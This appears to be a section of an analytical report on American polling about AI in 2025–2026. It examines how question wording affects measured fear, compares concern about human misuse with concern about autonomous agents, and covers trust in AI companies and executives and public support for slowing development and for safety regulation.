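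Poll results also depend on whether people can decline to take a side, as two Ipsos polls show. In September 2026, Ipsos found for Reuters that 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. In the October poll for ABC, almost everyone took a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good. If the two samples were otherwise alike, more of the undecided chose "good" (31 points) than "bad" (18 points) when they had to pick. Americans therefore look less worried in the Reuters poll when everyone is counted (39% negative against 57%), but more worried when only those with an opinion are counted (78% against 58%). The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found 39% negative in the summer of 2026, when 35% chose a middle answer.

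Pollsters can make this choice differently even within one survey. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), some questions offer "not sure" as an answer and others don't. When it isn't offered, people answering by telephone can still say they don't know, but people answering on the web can only skip the question.

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it is quicker than thinking of an objection. If a pollster asks people whether they agree that "AI is a danger to humanity", the bias makes the poll overstate fear. If the statement is "AI is safe", the poll overstates confidence. Asking people to choose between two opposing opinions avoids the problem, because there is no single statement to agree with. Quinnipiac asked such a question and found that 53% expect more harm than good from AI, while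 34% expect the opposite. That result is more reliable than if 53% had agreed with a warning about AI.

Order effects are changes in people's responses caused by the order of the questions or of the answer options. Someone who has just answered five questions about job losses will probably be gloomier about AI in general than someone who was first asked about its medical uses. People reading a list of answers also tend to favour the first ones, while people hearing it over the telephone tend to remember the last. Pollsters can't remove these effects, but they can vary the order so that the effects don't all favour the same answers. In a February 2026 poll on nuclear weapons, AP-NORC (2026) gave half of its 1,133 respondents the answers in reverse order, so that any advantage of coming first was shared between the two ends of the scale.

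A few extra words can also change the meaning of a question. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support fell because a data centre that raises people's bills is a worse offer, not because the wording confused them. Answers also change when a question names a particular part of life. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, reported in Balara's (2026) *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, a gap of 50 points. The gap was 5 points for people's daily lives.

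### Prompted fears and everyday worries

In most polls on AI, the pollster names a danger and then asks people about it. This measures how people judge the danger once they think about it, but not salience, which is how much the issue matters to them when nobody has brought it up.

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss, according to Travis M. in *What's scaring people about AI?*. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in essentially every field, ranked in the lower half, and the suffering of AI systems ranked last by a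 wide margin.

Twelve concerns in the middle of the list, including superintelligence, had similar scores, so their order is uncertain. All 12 averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". People therefore expressed some concern about superintelligence, but they worried more about what scammers, propagandists and governments might do with AI. The study also shows that people will express at least some worry about nearly any danger on a list. Someone who hasn't thought about armed drones all year may well call them extremely concerning after reading a paragraph about them.

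With an open-ended question, the pollster asks what worries people most, or what the country's most important problem is, and records their answers without offering a list. People mention only worries that are already on their minds. Their answers can miss a real fear they didn't think of at that moment, but are less likely to overstate how worried they are.

Asking people to rank issues also makes them weigh AI against other concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction but just 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without listing AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, compared with 5%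 of everyone else. That difference could easily be due to rounding, so expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on people's priorities.

Jain's title suggests that these voters don't care. Some may instead think no politician can do anything about it, or expect extinction so far in the future that rent and hospital bills matter more. Others may never have thought about it until the pollster asked, and Rethink Priorities calls answers like theirs pseudo-opinions. In its 2023 poll, 72% said AI worried them little or not at all in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% said it worried them a lot. Daily worry may have grown since then.

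Asking people to choose from a list of causes of extinction also lowers the figure for AI. In 2023, 4% picked AI as the single most likely cause and 42% picked nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov let its 1,128 respondents choose up to three causes, and 16% picked AI and 55% nuclear war (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The fourfold increase for AI doesn't show that fear of it rose fourfold, because allowing more choices adds a lot to the figure for a danger that many people would put second or third, even if nobody has become more afraid of it.

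People may also hide what they think. Some might conceal a fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, and others might claim to have one to avoid seeming naive. Rethink Priorities tried to detect this by asking people what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since there is no shame in guessing at other people's opinions. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap might mean that some people were hiding their fear, or only that they were bad at guessing.

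### Ignorance, films and news

People in the AI business sometimes attribute public fear to ignorance, which implies that people who know more about AI should be less afraid. Whether they are depends on how knowledge is measured. In *Study Report*, Travis M. reports no detectable link between how much participants in the Clearer Thinking study said they knew and how concerned they were (a correlation of −0.06, where 0 means no link and −1 or 1 a perfect one). Only 10 participants called themselves experts, so the study provides little evidence about experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored people on their knowledge of what current systems can do and found that those with higher scores were more likely to see risks in advanced AI and to want stronger regulation. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so it would be useful for an independent group to replicate the result.

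In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, voters with more education were less likely to view AI negatively. But graduates also earn more and do different work, so this doesn't show that learning about AI makes people less afraid of it.

Young adults are the hardest group to explain with the ignorance theory. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 34% of people under 30 said they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5% of those over 65. They are also the group that has grown more worried since 2023. CBS News (2026) suggested that familiarity might explain why younger people in its May poll were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. But two months earlier, Quinnipiac found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs, so the pattern may not exist.

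Part of the fear may have little to do with AI. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 respondents to a Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI's risks. The most alarmed group made up 29%. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving. The researchers conclude that both judgements reflect a broader view of the world. Another possibility is that some people pick strong answers to every question. Either could help explain why one person reports more fear of AI than another, but not why national concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, unless millions of people changed their outlook or how they answer surveys in a year.

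Films can't by themselves have caused the 2023 jump either, because *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and stories of rebellious machines are older still. The top concerns in the Clearer Thinking study, which included fake videos and scams, also aren't typical film plots. Films may still affect what people picture when a pollster says "computers that can think for themselves". None of these polls asked about films, but an experiment could test for this effect by showing a film to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

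In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments testing the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. Reading a few headlines is a weaker influence than months of news, and the experiments can't show whether the same warnings distract lawmakers or editors.

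Outside the experiments, alarming news in the summer of 2026 barely changed answers to general questions about AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI had a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac found no increase since March in the share expecting more harm than good. The news may still have raised fear of extinction in particular, since Quinnipiac and Politico both asked about it while the warnings were in the headlines, but confirming this would require answers to the same question from before the summer.

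### Rising use and rising concern

Quinnipiac found that concern about AI rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, and disappointed new users can't account for all of that rise. The share of adults who said they never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% over the same year, according to TechSpot, so new users made up a net 6% of adults. Even if all of them had turned against AI, almost half of the rise would have come from people whose habits hadn't changed.

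At any given time, people who use AI tend to like it more than people who don't. They may have liked it before they started using it, or something else, such as their job, may affect both. In the NBC News poll, 77% of professional managers had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 50% of blue-collar workers and 30% of retirees. A manager may use a chatbot because the firm pays for it, and may feel relaxed about AI because the job seems secure. Giving a warehouse worker a chatbot wouldn't make that worker's job more secure, so it might not make the worker less fearful.

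To find out whether using AI makes people approve of it, researchers would have to give a random group access to it and compare their opinions with everyone else's a few months later. Following the same people over several years would also help, by showing whether their opinions changed before or after they started using AI. A poll with a new sample each time neither controls who uses AI nor tracks how each person's opinion changes.

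### What polls can establish

Asking a well-chosen sample the same question repeatedly can show which way opinion leans, how it is changing and which groups differ. Polls can't give an exact count of fearful Americans, because there is no one correct wording. Headlines can also overstate the results. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is about the Politico poll, in which the most common of the three worried answers was that the risk was moderate, which falls short of terror.

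Polls also cannot measure the danger itself. Commenting on the same results, Talking Points Memo said that majority opinion is not a good guide to reality on this question. Few respondents have a way to check whether a developer can control its systems.

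## Whether people fear the machines or those who control them

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking a flight or probing a computer network, instead of only answering questions. Of those asked, 52% chose people using AI and 33% chose agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

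Chance could explain a gap of about 5 points between the two answers in a poll of this size, but not the 19-point gap Quinnipiac found. Quinnipiac also asked the question soon after public warnings about rogue agents, which should have made the second answer more popular than usual.

People who fear one danger more may still fear the other. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults the same month, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). So the 33% in Quinnipiac's poll are those who fear autonomous AI more than misuse, and many others fear it too.

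Misuse ranked above loss of control in surveys well before the summer of 2026. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic. Respondents cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue" (Anthropic, 2026). *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Respondents rated how likely various problems were to affect large numbers of people within 10 years, and cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation were among the likeliest. They thought it about 7% less likely that AI systems would act against their users' values, and less likely still that an accident with a critical system would kill a tenth of humanity.

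The ranking has therefore held for eight years and across several ways of asking the question, but it may partly reflect familiarity. Anthropic notes that the most common fears in its survey all have precedents in older technology. Almost everyone has received a fraudulent email, but nobody has lived through a large disaster caused by a machine acting against human instructions.

### Which people the public has in mind

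Respondents who chose "humans" in Quinnipiac's question could have meant swindlers, terrorists, foreign governments or the heads of AI companies. The same answer could therefore come from people who might welcome a powerful developer that stops swindlers from using its AI and from people who fear the developer itself.

Other polls show that people worry about both those who might misuse AI and the companies that develop it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 75% of respondents to a survey of 1–5 October were concerned about bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks. In May CBS News (2026) had asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science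 and medicine or to make people's tasks simpler. Many respondents must have attributed both selfish and useful aims to them.

Voters have grown more suspicious of technology companies since 2019, before ChatGPT was released, but their sense of control over technology has not changed. In June 2026, 52% thought Big Tech was the greater threat to the country's future and 47% thought big government was, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In the same poll, 79% said they control technology and 20% said it controls them, the same as nearly 30 years ago.

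That contrast is consistent with people fearing the owners of the machines more than the machines themselves, but it doesn't prove that they do. "Big Tech" includes shops and social networks as well as frontier developers. And people who say they control technology may be thinking of their phones, which they can switch off, rather than an agent running in somebody else's data centre.

### Trust in the companies and their leaders

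Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all, with the last two groups making up the 74% in the headlines. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, as The Straits Times reported. The two polls measure different things, because someone can believe that a company's leaders are honest and still think they have done too little.

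The choice of answers offered affects measured trust in AI leaders as much as it affects measured fear. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) says that only 12% agreed that the leaders are "generally credible and trustworthy". Just 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Quinnipiac instead asked people to rate their trust, and someone who has never thought about AI executives can truthfully say they have not so much trust in them, or none. The 74% must therefore include many people who lack a reason to trust these leaders, as well as those with a definite reason to distrust them.

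Trust in AI companies differs by income, much as fear of AI does. Morning Consult asked whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who said yes minus the share who said no, was −14 among all adults, −22 among those earning less than $50,000 and +11 among those earning $100,000 or more.

TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. That is higher than for energy utilities (54%), arms manufacturers (52%) and Big Tech (50%), but lower than for social media companies (64%). According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Among Britons who use AI every day, 41% view the companies favourably and 34% unfavourably. Among those who never use it, 76% view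 them unfavourably. As with fear of AI, these opinions could be a cause or a result of how much people use it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that people have long suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them, and that AI is only the latest case, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust* (2026). An executive has an obvious interest in tracing distrust to events before his company existed. The American figures fit his account fairly well, since net trust is −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies. The British figures fit it less well, because AI companies are 9 points more unpopular than Big Tech, which they shouldn't be if they had only inherited its reputation.

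### Whether the public tells developers apart

Most people don't have a preferred leader for AI development, although one would expect them to if they believed that safety depends on who leads. In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight large technology and AI companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. As reported in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), 59% chose none of them or were unsure, and 10% chose Google, the most for any company.

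Veleonis is a consultancy that advises leaders on matters including public opinion, so it has a commercial reason to present distrust as a serious problem. But the same poll rules out the explanation that voters simply dislike picking companies from a list, since 54% chose Google for online search and 34% chose Apple for privacy on phones. People will name a company when they have used its product for years, but few have comparable experience of how a company tests an AI model before releasing it.

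Combining "none" with "unsure" also treats voters who have studied all eight companies and decided to trust none of them the same as voters who know too little to judge, such as those who couldn't say what Anthropic makes. Polls by other organisations suggest that the second kind of voter is common.

Having heard of a company is the most basic knowledge a person can have of it. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies on a list they had heard of. Google was recognised by 96%, OpenAI by 74%, Anthropic by 47% and xAI by 15%. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had invented, so few people were ticking boxes at random. Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic.

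Far fewer people form an opinion. Morning Consult asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing" and lets them answer that they don't know. The table gives the percentages for March and April 2026. The last column is approximate, especially for xAI, because it is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns.

| Brand | No opinion | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Trust, among those with an opinion |
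|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 47 | 38 | 15 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 73 | 17 | 9 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 44 | 32 | 23 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 32 | 38 | 30 | 56 |
| xAI | 80 | 9 | 11 | 45 |

People who have an opinion distinguish between these brands, and they trust them more often than not, except for xAI. These results are much more favorable than what Quinnipiac found for AI companies' leaders, partly because the question names a brand, often one whose product people use, and people who know nothing about it can be left out of the count.

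The last column doesn't allow a fair comparison between developers, though, because a different group of people rated each brand. About a quarter of adults have an opinion on Anthropic, and they probably follow AI news more closely than the two-thirds who have one on Meta AI. Anthropic's score could rise or fall if everyone else learned about it. "The right thing" also doesn't refer specifically to safety. A person might trust Gemini because Google Maps has been reliable for them.

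People judge a product and its maker differently. Morning Consult puts Americans' net trust in ChatGPT at 18 points, about twice their net trust in its maker, OpenAI. YouGov's *How does ChatGPT compare to other AI brands among Americans* gives ChatGPT a general likability score of 22.4 among people aware of it, compared with 15.2 for Anthropic's Claude. But in the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the most visible companies in America by reputation, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026).

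Politics may be part of the reason. OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's differed by only one point. Axios notes that companies with narrower partisan gaps generally scored higher. Earlier in the year, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some respondents may have rewarded the company for this safety-related decision, but the ranking can't separate its effect from other influences on the company's reputation.

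It is also hard to reconcile with the co/efficient poll of the same month, in which voters viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively by margins of 20 to 42 points. When most people have no opinion of a company, the result depends heavily on whom the pollster asks and how firmly it presses them for an answer.

CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry figures to handle AI responsibly. About 75% distrusted Amodei, and about 70% distrusted each of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Distrust was highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 81%, and lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%.

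But in the October survey by Navigator Research, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei, and 65% with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. If young adults know Amodei no better than other people do, at least 58 of the 75 points come from people who don't know who he is. Young adults may know him somewhat better, but hardly enough to account for those 58 points. Most of them were judging him by his job title, and they judged him more harshly than Musk, whose record they could have looked at.

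Among people in Navigator's poll who had an opinion of each executive, 39% viewed Musk favourably, 37% Altman, 34% Zuckerberg and 33% Amodei. The differences are too small to mean much, given how few people had an opinion of Amodei. The co/efficient poll found a much wider spread, with net favourability of −3 for Nadella, −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg. For Amodei to score −33 among all voters, at least 33% would need a negative opinion of him, whereas Navigator found 12%. Veleonis doesn't explain in its announcement how the pollsters counted people who had never heard of an executive.

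People feel much less pressure to invent an opinion when they can answer in their own words. In May 2026 the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies named six companies working on AI, along with their products, and asked people whether they had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart, according to its *Focus Poll* (2026). None of these polls asked people to compare the developers' safety work, and the answers would be hard to interpret because so few people could describe that work.

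### Companies, governments and scientists

Distrust of developers doesn't naturally lead to trust in government, because people generally don't think the government would manage AI more safely. They didn't in 2018 either.

Zhang and Dafoe asked each person how much confidence they had in five institutions, drawn at random from a list of 15, to develop AI. They then asked the same about managing AI's development and use, drawing from a slightly different list. About half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI, and 44% had that much confidence in technology companies. For managing AI, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies and only 26% in the federal government.

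Facebook, as Meta was then called, came last on both lists, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all as a developer of AI. The survey took place weeks after Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained Facebook users' data. That scandal can't fully explain the distrust, because a smaller survey by the same researchers had found the same distrust in 2017. People also had less confidence in each large company the survey named than in "tech companies" as a group, which is one reason to be careful when comparing polls about the industry with polls about a single developer.

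Two recent surveys asked related questions.

| Institution | Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018: confident in it | Anthropic, late 2025: trust it to make decisions about AI | Laughlin, May 2026: net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology or AI companies | 44% to develop, 41% to manage | 15% | −14 |
| Federal government | 26% to manage | 20% | −28 |
| State and local government | not listed here | 19% | −22 |
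| Universities or independent experts | 50% to develop | 43% | −3 |
| US military | 49% to develop | not listed here | not listed here |

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI and campaigns for mandatory independent testing of frontier models, a policy that looks more attractive if the public trusts independent experts and distrusts companies. Still, the lowest trust figure in its published survey was for its own industry, and Morning Consult, which has no such campaign, also found that people trust universities much more than AI companies. Anthropic's figures don't show how people see Anthropic itself, because the question treated AI companies as one group.

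The 41% and 15% in the table don't show a fall in trust, because the first figure is about technology companies managing AI, the second is about AI companies making decisions, and the surveys offered different answers. Companies ranked above government in 2018 and in Morning Consult's survey, but below it in Anthropic's. Perhaps people think companies are better at using the technology but have less right to decide how everyone else will live with it. Universities and experts ranked above both, whatever the question.

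In the co/efficient poll, 83% of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. In the May CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. In October, 44% of respondents trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy, according to Navigator Research, which also publishes guidance on political messaging. On AI, 32% trusted the Democrats more and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more.

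The American public and AI specialists disagree more visibly about the military than about any other institution. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares the public's answers with those of machine-learning researchers, who rated how much they trusted institutions to shape advanced AI, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The researchers had little trust in the military of the country where they worked. They gave the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, and rated neutral scientific organisations highest. Like the public, they ranked Facebook as the least trustworthy of the American technology companies.

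Specialists and the public both trust scientists most, but universities and scientific bodies don't train the most capable models. People are asked to take on trust the organisations that do.

### The comparison with modified food and vaccines

One explanation for fear of AI is that people can't judge a complicated technology for themselves, so they judge the institutions behind it. A commentary in IPS Journal makes this case with two older examples. The share of Americans who believed that genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists surveyed by a large American scientific association considered it safe. The share who called vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The commentary attributes the vaccine decline mainly to falling trust in institutions and sources of information, and much less to new scientific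 evidence.

Research on other technologies links support for a technology to trust in those who control it. Zhang and Dafoe review studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept genetically modified food, while those who distrusted the food industry were more likely to oppose it. In studies of nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of molecules, Americans with less confidence in the industry's leaders thought the technology riskier.

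Zhang and Dafoe looked for the same pattern with AI and didn't find it. They measured support for developing AI on a scale from −2 to 2 and tested whether trust in companies, the US government or international bodies predicted it, after allowing for age, education and other traits. All the estimated effects were 0.03 or smaller and could have been chance.

That result deserves some weight, but it is eight years old, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis. Before people said how much they supported AI, they also read five examples of its uses, from a list that included translating languages and blocking junk email. Few people need to trust a company's directors to approve of uses like these. If they were asked today about systems that might take their jobs, their opinion of whoever builds those systems might matter more.

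Comparisons between countries give the theory mixed support. According to IPS Journal, at least half the population in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trusts the government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States, and people in those four countries are far more excited about AI. In Morning Consult's figures, net trust in ChatGPT is higher in Nigeria (80), India (73) and South Korea (47) than in the United States (18), but lower in Sweden (about 11). Nigeria and India also differ from the United States in income, age and much else, any of which could matter more than trust in government.

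People also behave differently with AI than they did in the older cases. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, according to Laughlin. Average net trust in ten AI brands also rose at first, but it fell from a peak of about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 by April, while use kept growing. Shoppers who distrust genetically modified food can choose not to buy it, but office workers may have to use a chatbot because their employer has bought it. Even people who never use one can lose a job to it or receive a call faking a relative's voice.

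AI also differs from genetically modified food in what experts say about it. Most scientists said the food was safe and much of the public didn't believe them, so more trust in scientists would have meant less fear. But some of the gravest warnings about advanced AI come from scientists at the companies building it, such as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, so anyone who trusts him has a reason to become more afraid.

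The older cases mainly involved the safety of the product itself. Modified soya sauce might be bad for the person who eats it, whereas a stranger could use AI to break into your bank account. If the worry is about what people will do with AI, as it was for 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents, trusting the developer resolves only part of it, because the person who misuses AI may be a customer of that developer or of its least careful rival.

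## What people want done, and by whom

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and most don't want developers to set their own safety rules. They agree less about who should set the rules, and pollsters rarely ask what people would give up to have them.

### How fast AI should develop

In late September 2026, 30% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University wanted US AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose. Another 14% wanted the current pace to continue and 5% wanted a faster one, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

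About a week earlier, CBS News had found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. That is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because Quinnipiac asked about a halt that would end once someone had checked the systems.

Other pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% said it was and 8% said it was too slow. In early June, YouGov (2026) had found a similar share, 65%, saying too quickly, and 1% saying too slowly. The two polls differ more on Republicans, of whom 66% said too quickly in YouGov's poll and 54% in AP-NORC's. President Trump's resistance to a slowdown may have changed some minds over the summer, but the pollsters also recruit people differently, and two polls aren't enough to separate these explanations.

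Support for a slowdown looks weaker in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll because nearly a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer. According to The Straits Times, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Among those who took a side, 81% favoured slowing down (55 divided by 68), close to the 80% for Quinnipiac (77 divided by 96). AP-NORC's figure stays near 65% even without the people who gave no answer. Quinnipiac's may be higher because its question tied a slower pace to checking safety, a purpose few people would object to.

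None of these questions specifies how long a slowdown should last or who would enforce it. A respondent who wants companies to slow down could be thinking of a voluntary agreement between rival companies, a federal law or a treaty with China.

### Who should set the rules

Quinnipiac found that 91% of Americans think it is important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% opposed the requirement. "Independent" could mean that the standards come from a federal agency, a university or a private laboratory that the companies pay.

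Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In the CBS News poll, people tended to think companies and government share responsibility for managing AI, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. These views are compatible. Airlines, for example, carry out their own safety checks under rules that a government agency enforces.

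Few people seem to want AI companies to regulate themselves. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which likely voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. Most of the policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which is a harder test than asking only whether people favor safety. But the institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose the objections itself, and the 1,007 respondents came from opt-in panels.

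Americans who want government rules often doubt that the government will write good ones. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

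People can want the government to regulate AI and still doubt that it will do it well. They can also doubt it for opposite reasons. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, thinks government will do too little. She complained to AP that the president lets AI companies do whatever they want, and she expected little more from the Democrats. Other people may expect clumsy rules that hold back useful products. Answers to a question about "faith" in the government don't separate the two groups.

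### Safety and competition with China

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. According to Bloomberg's report on the poll, published in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), it is unclear how respondents rank the two aims.

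At least half of Quinnipiac's respondents must have given both answers, because 81% and 69% add up to 150%. The two answers can be consistent, since people can value two things and still rank one above the other. AP-NORC's survey hints at the ranking, as about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China.

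In the CBS News poll, most people wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both could happen only if China slowed down too, or if the United States had a large enough lead to give some of it up for safety.

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between caution and speed in AI development. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll that contrasted getting AI right with advancing quickly. A Fox News poll covered in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) mentioned China, as did an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). In the April survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The table shows the other results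 that have figures for both sides.

| Poll | What caution might cost, in the question | For caution | For speed, or against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | Slower progress | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |
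| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |

People prefer caution by a wide margin under every wording, even when the question mentions a trade-off. But the costs in these questions are mild. For the 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted AI to slow down or stop, slower development isn't a cost, so the words "even if it slows down AI development" mention a cost only to the others. The Axios Harris question made caution easy to choose because it set slower progress against rushing and risking mistakes, which hardly anyone wants.

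A stricter test would specify the loss, such as a new cancer drug arriving five years later or the Chinese army acquiring a powerful system first. Many people expect AI to bring medical breakthroughs, according to CBS News, so a delay might matter to them. In Politico's poll, support for a local data centre fell when even a small drawback was mentioned. Support for safety rules might hold up better, but these polls don't test it against a specific loss.

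### The November 2026 elections

In a Quinnipiac poll before the midterm elections, nearly three-quarters of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This is weak evidence of how they would vote, because candidates also have a party, a record and positions on other issues, such as taxes. In an earlier poll, taken in early summer, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

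By November, data centres were the most visible AI issue in the campaign. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes this combined majority as voters for whom data centres were a top issue. That overstates the result, since a voter can call several issues major. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher, and CBS News also found that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

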